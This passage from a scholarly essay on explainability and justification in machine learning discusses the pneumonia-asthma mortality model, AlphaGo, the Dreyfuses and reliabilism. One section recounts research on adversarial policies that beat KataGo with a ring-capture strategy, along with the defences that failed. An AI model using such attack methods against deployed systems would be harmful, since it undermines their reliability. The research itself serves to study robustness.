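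The group's first comparison of methods, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), used the records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died. Clinical experts chose 46 facts about each patient that might be relevant to survival, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained eight models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

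One model used logistic regression, which multiplies each finding by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Another was a small neural network with about 600 weights. A third method, the rule learner, produced lists of 90 to 427 if–then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives two of these rules as examples. A patient under 23 whose blood oxygen is above a certain level is at low risk, and a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below 60 is at high risk.

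The researchers mainly wanted to know how many of the patients that a model predicted would survive had died. For every model, fewer than 1.5% of the 30% of patients it rated safest died. The eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other across the whole range the researchers examined. Cooper and colleagues calculated that it would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients to show that any of the other models really differed from logistic regression.

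*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, compares the models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing would score 0.5. On another set of records, the best neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, while on the 14,199 patients the gap was only about 0.02.

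### Which model showed the pattern

Many retellings say that the neural network rated asthma patients as low risk. The ethicist Alex John London says this in a 2019 essay that is otherwise one of the most careful discussions of the case. The original papers, from 1995 and 1997, do not support this claim. They mention asthma only as one of the facts recorded about each patient and report no rule about it.

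Caruana, who had worked on the original study, described the case with colleagues two decades later. They say that the rule learner learned the rule "patients with asthma have lower risk". Logistic regression learned the same pattern, as a negative weight on asthma. They infer that the neural networks "certainly" learned it too, because they were more accurate than the rule learner. This is very plausible, but they do not report that anyone checked.

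Someone could have checked how a network treated asthma without understanding its weights, by giving it the same patient's record with and without asthma and comparing the two predicted risks. Such tests can be quite easy to run on an opaque system, but knowing what to test for is difficult. The group knew several ways to deal with asthma in the networks, such as retraining them without that information, but decided not to use the networks on patients because nobody could tell what else needed fixing. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who may also get especially intensive care and so die less often. A network could have learned to recommend sending them home, and no one would have known to check. The group chose logistic regression, in which a person could find the weight for asthma and change it.

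### A correct prediction and a fatal decision

An example with invented numbers shows how the pattern could be true and dangerous. Suppose 20,000 pneumonia patients look equally mild on arrival, and half of them have asthma. Doctors send everyone with asthma to intensive care and give everyone else an ordinary bed.

| Patients | Deaths under current care | Deaths if all went home |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 with asthma | 90 (0.9%) | 800 (8%) |
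| 10,000 without asthma | 110 (1.1%) | 140 (1.4%) |

A model trained on these records predicts a risk of 0.9% for patients with asthma and 1.1% for the others. Both figures are exactly right and will remain so for next year's patients if the care stays the same, so no test of the model's predictions will reveal an error.

Suppose the hospital starts sending home everyone whose predicted risk is below 1%. All the patients with asthma go home, where 800 of them die, while the others stay and 110 die. Total deaths rise from 200 to 910. If the hospital had instead sent home only the patients without asthma, 230 patients would have died. The model's predictions are accurate for every group, but they rank the groups in the wrong order for deciding whom to send home.

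The reason is that the model's figure is an average over the kinds of care that patients received:

P(death | asthma) = the sum, over each kind of care, of P(care | asthma) × P(death | asthma, care)

In the example, every patient with asthma went to intensive care, so their probability of being at home is zero. The 8% risk at home is multiplied by that zero and therefore does not affect the risk calculated from the records. A prediction describes what will happen if the hospital treats patients as before. To decide whom to send home, the hospital needs to know the effect of an intervention, which is what would happen if it changed their care. No learning method, readable or opaque, can extract this effect from these records alone.

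The Pittsburgh group understood the general problem, which was that all 14,199 patients had been in hospital, so the data didn't show how anyone fared at home. Cooper and colleagues state that using the predictions to choose where to treat people requires assuming that a patient who is very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. Ambrosino and colleagues make the same point, so they label their two classes "low risk" and "high risk" instead of "treat at home" and "admit".

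They also built in a safeguard, and its failure to help patients with asthma shows how hard this kind of error is to catch by ordinary means. Wrongly calling a patient low risk is worse than wrongly calling one high risk, so they penalized the first mistake more heavily when the program selected its rules. With a penalty 30 times as large, the program labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low risk, and 15 of these died. That met the clinicians' target of about 1%, although overall accuracy dropped from 90% to 45% because the program now called so many survivors high risk. The penalty could not help patients with asthma because, when intensive care saved one of them, "low risk" was the correct answer according to the records.

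### The principle that exposed it

A doctor who reads the rule about asthma has an immediate reason to doubt it. Asthma narrows the airways, and pneumonia fills parts of the lungs with fluid, so someone with both has less breathing capacity to spare. This principle implies that asthma should make pneumonia more dangerous. If the records show the opposite, something else must be protecting these patients. It may be extra care, since doctors give more care to the people they think are in most danger. According to Caruana and colleagues, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average.

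The authors give no figures for this, and the papers from the 1990s do not report which patients went to intensive care. Other explanations are possible. For instance, people with asthma may watch their breathing closely and come to hospital sooner. A doctor can reject the rule as a guide to sending people home without knowing which explanation is right, because under either one the low death rate was observed in patients who reached a hospital and stayed there.

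The rule that asthma patients are at low risk relies on a sign rather than a cause, like Aristotle's argument that the planets are near because they do not twinkle. Asthma was a good sign of survival in these hospitals. Astronomers can rely on the planets' steady light without making it a worse sign, because their beliefs do not move the planets. But a hospital that relies on the asthma rule changes the care that made asthma a sign of survival, and the rule then rates high-risk patients as low risk.

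In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the same 14,199 patients. A *generalized additive model* uses a separate curve to convert each finding's value into points, then adds up the points. Their version also had ten terms for pairs of findings, such as age and cancer, for 56 terms in all. The total, *s*, is the logarithm of the odds of death, so the probability of death is 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). A patient whose findings add no points has an *s* of about −2.2, or a 10% risk of death.

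Anyone can follow what such a model does with asthma. Being 86 adds 0.35 points, which raises the risk from 10% to 13.6%. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) found that a history of asthma in the same records was associated with 20% lower odds of death, which is the same as subtracting 0.22 points. That would lower the 86-year-old's risk to 11.2%. A doctor who distrusts the asthma term can delete it, which returns the risk to 13.6%, or reverse its sign, which makes the risk 16.5%.

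Caruana and colleagues allow for either repair, but the records give no reason to prefer one over the other, and the real risk for an 86-year-old with asthma at home might be far higher than either repaired model would predict. The principle shows the direction of the model's error but not its size. XPLAIN's causal model likewise did not determine how large a dose reduction should be.

Caruana and colleagues also found patterns in the model that the original study had missed. Chronic lung disease and chest pain each appeared to lower the risk of death, and they suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. They call the chest pain item "history of chest pain", which sounds like an old heart complaint. But the 1997 list seems to give the same item as *pleuritic* chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. People with that pain may see a doctor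 sooner. An oddly shaped heart-rate curve also led Caruana and colleagues to discover that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, because the database entered a zero whenever a value was normal or missing.

In this case, making the model readable does not seem to have made it less accurate. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, an opaque method that averages many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 AAAS conference abstract, describes it as equal to the best neural networks the group had trained on the data years before. Readable models may not always match opaque ones, however. Here, experts had already chosen and named the 46 facts that described each patient, so a curve for each fact is easy to read. A separate curve for each of the millions of pixels in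 an X-ray would mean nothing to a doctor.

### The same pattern in later patients

The asthma records are almost forty years old, and better data might not have the same problem. Lengerich and colleagues looked for similar patterns in three sets of intensive care records from one Boston hospital system, which together span about three decades. The most recent set covers 76,540 hospital stays.

The risk of death rises as blood sodium climbs above the healthy range, but in all three datasets the risk falls again above 150 units, the usual threshold for a more serious excess. Patients above 155 died less often than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. Unlike the pneumonia data, the newest records include treatments, and they show that doctors gave much more water and electrolyte replacement to patients with levels of about 150 or higher.

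Creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, shows a similar pattern. In the newest records, risk is highest for patients with moderately raised levels and falls sharply for those with the highest levels. The use of continuous dialysis jumps at two creatinine levels. The pattern is stronger in the newest records than in earlier ones. The authors attribute this to better treatment, and if they are right, medical progress can make records more misleading for a model that does not take treatment into account. A model trained on such data could lead a hospital to withhold treatment from patients who are alive because of it.

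Lengerich and colleagues also report that the effects of asthma, chest pain and lung disease in the pneumonia data did not depend on the type of model they used. This supports Caruana's inference that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern, though Lengerich and colleagues did not inspect those networks.

The researchers also used the strange curves to form a hypothesis about treatment. If patients with very high creatinine do better than those with moderately high creatinine, perhaps dialysis would help some of the second group as well. This hypothesis came from comparing a pattern in the data with what doctors know about kidneys. The researchers accept that establishing causes would take new studies that follow patients forward in time. Dialysis has risks, and patients who receive it may differ from the rest in ways the records do not show.

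### London's defence of unexplained results

In his 2019 essay, London argues that people who demand principles from medical AI are asking for more than medicine can provide. He agrees that Swartout's standard, that a system should justify its advice by principles of the domain, suits fields like structural engineering, because engineers know nearly all the causes that decide whether a bridge will stand. Doctors seldom know that much. They prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain. Careful trials can show that a treatment works even if nobody knows why.

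London's other argument is that plausible principles have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and much of the tissue around it, because they reasoned that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that this theory was false. Trials also refuted the theory that led doctors to treat advanced breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant. Researchers who expected vitamins to prevent lung cancer had to stop a large trial early because the people taking beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were getting more cancer and dying more often. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, even though there was usually a theory for why they would work.

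London argues that if explanations are this unreliable, a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to explain is risking patients' lives. He calls this preference "a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence of a benefit that makes up for the lost accuracy. Like Durán and Formanek, he would justify relying on an opaque system with evidence from outside the computation, in his case evidence of how well the system performs a particular task.

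London applies this to the asthma case, arguing that the model was wrong only if it was meant to estimate how sick people would be without treatment. As a forecast of who would die under standard care, it was correct, and a hospital could use it to find patients who need more than standard care. He concludes that developers should specify the task, test the system on that task and discourage every other use, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

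He also warns that people who can see an association in a readable model tend to take it for a cause. The 2015 paper gives this worry some support. It reports that the risk curve for age jumps at 67 and suggests that retirement may have changed people's activity or insurance. It suggests that another jump, at 86, may occur because doctors treat the very old differently, or may not be real. The paper presents these explanations as guesses, but a less careful reader could make up a similar explanation for almost any curve.

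London is too optimistic when he says that, with fuller information about treatment, even a simple system would learn that asthma is very dangerous for patients who do not get intensive care. It could learn this only if the records included enough of these patients, and if they were otherwise similar to those who did get intensive care. But doctors do not choose at random. The asthma patients they kept out of intensive care were probably the ones who looked well, and many of them would have survived. Even with treatment data, a program might repeat the original mistake and predict that asthma patients do well without intensive care.

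The Pittsburgh group's later data had the same problem, because doctors had still decided which patients to admit to hospital. The 2005 study by Cooper and colleagues followed 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, some of whom had stayed at home. Including them filled the most obvious gap in the earlier records.

### Doctors who did without theories

Ancient doctors argued over much the same question. The Rationalists held that a physician must work out the hidden causes of a disease and derive the treatment from them. The Empiricists thought that nobody could know the hidden causes and that medicine did not need them. They relied on what they had seen themselves and what other doctors reported seeing. Galen, a second-century CE physician who wrote the fullest surviving accounts of the dispute, observed that the two schools often prescribed the same remedies and disagreed mainly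 about how to discover them.

Galen objected that experience alone cannot guide a doctor in a new case. The Empiricists handled new cases by a method they called "transition to the similar". If a remedy had worked on an arm, they might try it on a leg, and a doctor who had run out of quinces for treating diarrhoea might try medlars, another astringent fruit. But any two things are alike in some ways and different in others, and to decide which likenesses matter, a doctor seems to need some idea of *why* the quince works. Galen thought medicine needed both reasoning to discover treatments and experience to confirm them.

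Using the pneumonia model to decide which patients to send home is a transition to the similar. The new patients have the same disease as the old ones, and their ages and blood tests may match exactly. The only difference is that the new patients will spend the next week at home instead of in hospital. Someone who knows that care affects survival sees that this difference matters more than all the similarities. A program that searches the records for patterns could not detect it, because all the patients in the records were treated in hospital.

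An Empiricist has a good answer, close to London's. The records contained no experience of treating pneumonia patients at home, so a doctor who stuck strictly to experience would have claimed nothing about it. On this view, the error came from going beyond the evidence, and avoiding it required no theory of asthma. That seems right about this case, where the gap was large and the researchers had pointed it out in print. It is less helpful in ordinary practice, because every new patient differs from past ones in some respect, such as a different year, a different hospital or a new drug. To treat anyone, a doctor has to judge which of these differences are safe to ignore, and that judgement is usually based on principles.

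### Testing the decision

London's best examples also differ from the pneumonia model in that the intervention itself was tested. Researchers gave lithium to some patients and not to others and compared the results, so they could justify using it without knowing the mechanism. In the test on 4,352 pneumonia patients, nobody's care was based on the model's predictions. The test justified believing the forecasts, but not acting on them by changing the patients' care. Justifying that would take a record of decisions made using the forecasts. This is more a condition on London's view than an objection to it, because he does ask for prospective trials of a system before hospitals rely on it.

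The philosophers Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard have answered London on related grounds. They argue that whether a model's accuracy benefits patients depends on how doctors and patients interpret its outputs. Doctors may reasonably prefer a system they can interpret, and if they refuse to use an opaque one, its extra accuracy is wasted. A preference for the most accurate black box could therefore be a lethal prejudice too. The asthma case fits their argument well. A doctor who sees only "risk of death: 0.9%" may send the patient home, while one who can see that asthma *lowered* the figure could notice that something is wrong. But the doctor would need the relevant medical knowledge to notice this, and the argument from Hatherley and his colleagues does not remove London's worry that doctors will read causes into whatever they are shown.

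A trial of the decision might have caught the error without any principle. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues considered two designs. Assigning patients at random to home or hospital would give the best data, but they rejected it as unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home. They proposed instead to assign doctors at random to work with or without the model's advice. If the advised doctors' patients did at least as well, and more of them stayed at home, that would be evidence that the advice was useful.

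Such a trial tests the right thing, but it could easily have missed the danger to patients with asthma. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each half of the trial has 2,000 patients, of whom 100 have asthma, and that about 220 patients in each half die. If the advised doctors send all their asthma patients home, and these patients' risk of death rises from 1% to 8%, seven more will die. Chance alone would often make the two halves differ by 20 deaths, so the totals would not reveal the harm. If the advice helped other patients even slightly, the advised half could have fewer deaths overall.

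The doctors might also ignore the advice about asthma because they know it is wrong. No one would be hurt, and the trial would show that the model is safe when doctors overrule advice that conflicts with their medical knowledge. A hospital that later automated the decision would be relying on a result that depended on those doctors' judgment.

A large enough trial would reveal the problem if its designers planned from the start to analyze asthma patients separately. They cannot do this for every group, because among hundreds of groups a few will look harmed by chance. They have to choose which groups to analyze in advance, and a designer who chose asthma would probably do so because it makes pneumonia more dangerous.

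## AlphaGo: skill without principles anyone can state

A doctor could reject the rule about asthma because she could read it and knew a principle that conflicted with it. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, has no such rule to read. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap, but nobody could turn what it had learned into advice for other players.

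In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

These rules imply the result of perfect play from any position, and so which moves are best. Go therefore has something close to the first principles Aristotle wanted, and every beginner knows them. The difficulty is deriving the best moves from them. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives figures of about 250 legal moves per turn and about 150 turns per game. That makes 250^150, or roughly 10^360, possible sequences, far too many for any person or machine to search.

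### From a position to a move

AlphaGo's *policy network* takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. Silver and colleagues trained it on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an online server. It predicted the human's next move correctly 57% of the time in positions it had not seen. They then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted the copy's weights to favour moves that led to wins. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

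A *value network* estimates who will win from a given position, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). It was trained on 30 million positions from games the improved policy network played against itself.

AlphaGo used both networks to look ahead. For each move it considered, it stored the probability *P* from the policy network, the number of times *N* it had tried the move, and the average value *Q* of the positions the move had led to. At every step it followed the move with the highest total of

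*Q* + *u*, where *u* is proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*).

The bonus *u* steered the search towards moves that the policy network rated highly, and a move's bonus shrank each time the search tried it. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout, in which a cruder policy played both sides to the end of the game. It then updated *Q* for every move on the path to that position.

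In this example with invented numbers, *u* equals *P*/(1 + *N*). Move A has a probability of 0.6, five visits and an average value of 0.50, so its total is 0.50 + 0.6/6 = 0.60. Move B has a probability of 0.3, one visit and an average value of 0.48, so its total is 0.48 + 0.3/2 = 0.63, and the search tries B. The value network rates the resulting position at 0.7, but the playout ends in a loss, which counts as −1. The average of the two is −0.15, which lowers B's average value to 0.165. After this second visit, B's total is 0.165 + 0.3/3 = 0.265, so the search goes back to A. After many such rounds, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

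### Why nobody can read maxims off the weights

The policy network has about 3.9 million weights, judging by the layer sizes that Silver and colleagues report. Its input is 48 numbers for each point on the board, describing features such as the colour of the stone there and its group's liberties. The first layer combines these numbers over patches of five by five points. Eleven more layers combine the results over patches of three by three, and a final layer turns them into probabilities. The network applies the same weights all over the board and in every position, so a single weight affects its rating of almost every move. No maxim of Go has a definite place in AlphaGo, as the rule against tetracycline had in MYCIN. Even a complete understanding of the policy network would not explain a move, because the search can choose a different move from the one the network rates highest.

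Silver and colleagues published a record of how AlphaGo chose one move in an informal game against Fan Hui. It includes the ratings from both networks, the share of the search that each option received and the continuation AlphaGo predicted. Fan Hui replied with a different move, but said afterwards that he preferred the predicted one. A player can use such a record to explain accurately why AlphaGo chose a move, and the predicted continuation is some evidence that the move is good. But the record contains no general reason why such moves work in such positions, which a player would need for the next game.

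### Weinberger's world of particulars

David Weinberger, who writes about how technology changes people's ideas, has argued that such skill should change what we expect of knowledge. *Justifying knowledge* (2016), a magazine column, starts from Plato's example of the road to Larissa. Weinberger writes that we can justify a belief about an eclipse by deducing it from laws, but that practical decisions seldom allow this, and people end up arguing about the justifications too. After AlphaGo's victories he went further and called machine learning's justification "alien". A physicist's argument is human reasoning even if a layman can't follow it, whereas a network's calculations don't resemble human reasoning at all. Weinberger adds that the calculations may still be closer to the truth.

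His 2021 essay in Aeon contrasts two attitudes to opacity. One is that useful predictions make opacity worth accepting. The other, which Weinberger finds more interesting, is that these models work because they take in more particulars than any law people could grasp, so their opacity reflects what the world is like. He imagines a pattern of veins in the retina that predicts arthritis, but only if 50 other factors in the patient's record have certain values, which in turn depend on one another, so no doctor could use it as a rule. He still accepts the familiar laws. According to *Knowledge in the Age of AI*, Newton's laws are as true as ever, but no one can use them to predict whether there will be a traffic jam. By 2023 Weinberger was writing that "explicability is not a property of the universe, but inexplicability is".

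Go supports part of this. Its players know all the rules, and nothing in the game is hidden or left to chance, yet they still don't know where to move. But Weinberger is mistaken when he says that developers did not tell the Go program the rules. AlphaGo's inputs marked which moves were legal and what they would capture, and its search applied the rules at every step. The program therefore combined a great many particulars with some strict general rules.

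Weinberger's larger conclusion does not follow from AlphaGo's success. If particulars overwhelmed every regularity, a network trained on old positions would be useless in new ones. AlphaGo's victories show that Go has regularities beyond its rules that people had not stated, but not that people could never state them. Weinberger accepts that these models generalise, but replies that their generalisations are often beyond human understanding, give only probabilities, and cannot be applied without running the model. This describes AlphaGo fairly, but it replaces a claim about the universe with one about human limits, which researchers can test by trying to extract what a network has learned.

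He also suggests that such models succeed because they capture an essential truth about the world. They may instead capture a truth about the places the data came from, as in the asthma case he himself discusses.

### Experts who could only give examples

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that experts follow rules, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, traced the demand for principles to a mistake by Socrates. Their paper *From Socrates to Expert Systems* retells Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks a self-proclaimed expert on piety for the standard by which he recognises pious acts. Euthyphro gives examples instead. Craftsmen, poets and statesmen could not state their principles either, and Socrates concluded that none of them knew anything.

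Plato's explanation was that such experts had learned the principles in another life and forgotten them. The builders of expert systems made a similar assumption, that a specialist's rules operate out of sight. One of them, Edward Feigenbaum, complained that when he suggested a rule to an expert, the expert would reply that anyone who had seen enough cases would know it wasn't true. Knowledge then threatened to become "ten thousand special cases". The Dreyfuses think that this is exactly what expert knowledge is. They describe five stages in learning a skill:

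- A *novice* follows rules about features that anyone can recognise. A learner driver changes to second gear at ten miles an hour, and a new chess player exchanges pieces whenever the captured ones are worth more.
- An *advanced beginner* has seen enough examples to recognise things that are hard to define, such as a straining engine or a weakened king's side, and follows maxims about them.
- A *competent* performer notices more than she can handle and chooses a plan that tells her what to ignore. No rule picks the plan for her, so she feels responsible when it fails.
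- A *proficient* driver senses that she is entering a wet bend too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake or ease off the accelerator.
- An *expert* sees what to do as well, and does it.

On this account, people start with rules and end with cases, the reverse of what Plato and Feigenbaum expected. An expert who has to state his rules will recall the ones he learned as a beginner and no longer uses. As evidence, the Dreyfuses describe an experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard about once a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that Kaplan didn't need to calculate consciously. But he was only one player, and the result doesn't rule out unconscious rules, which Plato's successors had proposed.

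AlphaGo's policy network looks much like the Dreyfuses' expert. It rates the moves in a position in about three milliseconds. The improved version, without any search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which simulated 100,000 continuations for every move. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), the Dreyfuses had suggested that neural networks might show how people behave intelligently in a domain without having a theory of it. They thought some everyday domains might have no theory to find.

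The Dreyfuses underestimated what explicit rules could achieve. In about 1997 they wrote that programs built from experts' rules would be "at best competent". In May 1997, the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by using a hand-written formula to judge positions and searching through an enormous number of them. As the Dreyfuses could point out, no human plays like that. Their account of human expertise therefore does not show what a system without such expertise can achieve.

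Their criticism of Socrates also misses part of his purpose. Euthyphro was prosecuting his own father over a man's death, and his relatives thought it impious for a son to do so. Socrates wanted a standard that could settle a disputed case. A Go player who can't explain a move can show that similar moves have led to wins, but Euthyphro had no comparable record to point to, because piety has no agreed measure of success.

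The Dreyfuses object that courts would ridicule a ballistics expert who testified only that he had seen thousands of bullets and had no doubt which gun had fired this one. To persuade a jury, he has to cite marks and principles, even if he didn't use them to reach his conclusion. He could well be right more often than a colleague who argues better. But unless someone has tested him on bullets of known origin, the jurors can judge him only by his confidence, much like the jurors in the *Theaetetus*. Skill without principles can justify a belief if there is a record to check, and Go provides an unusually clear one.

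### Answering only the question asked

A third defence of judgement without principles comes from the mathematics of learning. Shafer (2009) recounts in *Comments on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"* that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked on classifying data in the Soviet Union in the 1960s and 1970s. Vapnik advised against solving a harder, more general problem as a step towards solving a particular one. Someone who has to label four new cases does not need a rule for all possible cases. Induction derives a general rule from known cases and applies it to new ones, whereas *transduction* goes directly from the known cases to the new ones.

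A botanist might have two labelled leaves, one 10 mm long from species A and one 90 mm long from species B. She has to sort four more leaves, measuring 20, 30, 48 and 60 mm. She might use induction to draw a boundary at 50 mm, halfway between the labelled leaves, and assign the first three leaves to A and the last to B.

If she reasoned by transduction, she would also use the lengths of the unlabelled leaves. If leaves of the same species tend to have similar lengths, the most likely division is at the widest gap. The six lengths in order are 10, 20, 30, 48, 60 and 90 mm, and the widest gap is between 60 and 90, which puts all four new leaves in species A. If this assumption is right, she would be using evidence that the midpoint rule ignored. She would also be claiming less, because this method does not determine the species of a 75 mm leaf.

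The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni brought transduction into philosophy, and Harman linked it to moral particularism, the view that people can judge particular cases well without general moral principles. In *Moral particularism and transduction*, Harman argues that a moral judgement can be reasonable without resting on an exceptionless principle, even a tacit one, because direct inference can work better than inference through a generalisation. He regards it as a difficult empirical question whether people really think this way.

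The leaves also show that a transductive verdict on one case can depend on which other cases are awaiting a verdict. Suppose two more leaves arrive the next day, with lengths of 70 and 80 mm. The gaps are now 10, 10, 18, 12, 10, 10 and 10, and the widest lies between 30 and 48. The leaves of 48 and 60 mm switch to species B, although nobody has examined them again or labelled another leaf. This may be a sensible response to new evidence in botany, but it would be strange in a moral case. Whether Euthyphro should prosecute his father surely does not depend on which other cases are waiting, and someone who objected to the verdict would have no rule to criticise.

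Transduction still relies on some generalities. The botanist assumed that the widest gap separates the species, which would be false if one species had both small young leaves and large old ones. Galen's objection to the ancient Empiricists also applies, because a person who reasons from case to case still needs some idea of which similarities matter.

AlphaGo's networks are not transductive, because training fixed their weights before the match and they can give an answer for any position. AlphaGo's search is closer in spirit to Vapnik's advice, since it examines only positions that can arise from the one on the board. But it applies the rules of Go rather than inferring labels from known cases.

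### A general rule without a statement

Harman and Kulkarni, replying to critics of their book, point out that a fixed neural network defines a function from inputs to classifications, and that this function specifies a rule. The same is true of a program that stores examples and gives each new case the label of the nearest one. With the two labelled leaves, that program would assign everything under 50 mm to A and everything over 50 mm to B, thus following the midpoint rule even though nobody had written it down.

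AlphaGo's training provides evidence that its networks generalised and did not just memorise cases. When Silver and colleagues first trained the value network on complete human games, its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network could memorise how each game had ended. They then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game, and it became nearly as accurate on new positions as on the training ones, with errors of 0.234 and 0.226.

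AlphaGo's networks follow a very general rule, so it is misleading to say that AlphaGo plays without rules. But nobody can usefully state that rule, and a printout of all the weights would specify it without explaining why any move is good. The Dreyfuses foresaw part of this when they noted that someone could always name the patterns that a network's units detect, and then describe the network as applying rules about those patterns. But training the network on one more example might change what the units detect, so the named patterns need not be the basic structure of the subject. That is a good reason not to mistake a description of a network for a theory of Go. Some networks may still find basic structure, but researchers can investigate this only by examining particular networks.

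The Dreyfuses also asked what it means for a network to generalise wrongly. A network that gives an unexpected answer might only be classifying cases in a different way. In Go, however, the rules determine which groups of stones are safe, and an attack published in 2022 showed that a superhuman program misjudged this.

### Losing to a player that amateurs can beat

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned mostly by playing itself, like AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero. They trained an opponent, or *adversary*, against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could look up which moves KataGo's network favoured but could not see its weights. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

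The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting the researchers estimate is much stronger than the best humans, yet the adversary lost to amateurs. It beat KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99%, and it often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. More search helped only a little. When KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

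Other programs trained like AlphaGo have the same weakness, though Wang and colleagues did not test AlphaGo itself. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He could win even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat almost anyone.

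KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, a new version won all 50 games in one test against the original adversary. The researchers then trained the adversary further. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of its games against the same version of KataGo running at a higher search setting.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and new adversaries defeated all of them:

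- *More training on known attacks.* An adversary with a larger ring won 56% of its games against KataGo's network of May 2024, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. Another adversary beat an earlier version by inducing it to give away two stones for no benefit.
- *Nine rounds of attack and defence.* The researchers trained an adversary and a defender in turn. The last defender could beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new one, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of games at a superhuman setting.
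- *A different kind of network.* The researchers replaced the network that builds up its view of the board from small patches with a vision transformer, which does not work that way. It lost to ring attacks as well, so they suspect that the cause lies in learning by self-play.

According to Tseng and colleagues, people can easily tell a novice how to defend against the ring attack, and the variants that defeated each new defence are no harder for a human to handle than the original. The rules treat a ring like any other group, so a player who remembers one simple principle, to count the ring's liberties, can protect rings of every size. Even after hundreds of thousands of training games, KataGo's defences did not carry over smoothly from one ring to the next.

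## A face classifier and AlphaFold: justification by reliability

KataGo's long run of wins gave no hint that an amateur could beat it with a ring of stones. Yet a record of success is the main reason to trust most opaque systems, so anyone defending them must explain when a good record justifies believing the next answer. The most detailed defence builds on reliabilism.

### Espresso machines and algorithms

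The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out this view in 1979. In the form that Durán and Formanek use, a person is justified in believing a proposition at a given time if the belief results from a reliable process. A process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs, even if it sometimes produces false ones.

Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. A bad machine may make an excellent cup by luck, and that cup tastes just as good, but the owner of a reliable machine is more likely to get another good cup tomorrow.

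Durán and Formanek's *computational reliabilism* of 2018 keeps Goldman's formula and narrows two of its terms. The proposition p now concerns the results of a computer simulation, and m is a reliable simulation. They also add a demand that Goldman rejected, which is that researchers who rely on a method for checking a simulation must have reasons to think that the method is itself reliable. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. They name four sources of reliability:

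- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build several different models of the same thing and see which results they share. One team compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy, one that followed individual people and one that followed whole populations.
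- *A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.* Programmers keep techniques that have worked and drop those that have failed.
- *Expert knowledge.* Durán and Formanek consider this a weak source on its own, because an expert's judgement may be idiosyncratic.

The list suits simulations better than trained networks. Verification checks a program against equations written beforehand, and a network trained on photographs has no such equations. Its reliability therefore has to be established mostly by validation.

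Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. Someone is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. To achieve this, its developers must have specified, coded and maintained it using reliability indicators, which Durán sorts into three types:

1. *Technical performance*, such as accuracy, error rates, the handling of data and tests on unusual cases.
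2. *Computer-based scientific practice*, meaning how far the system incorporates scientific concepts, causal structures, theories and expert knowledge.
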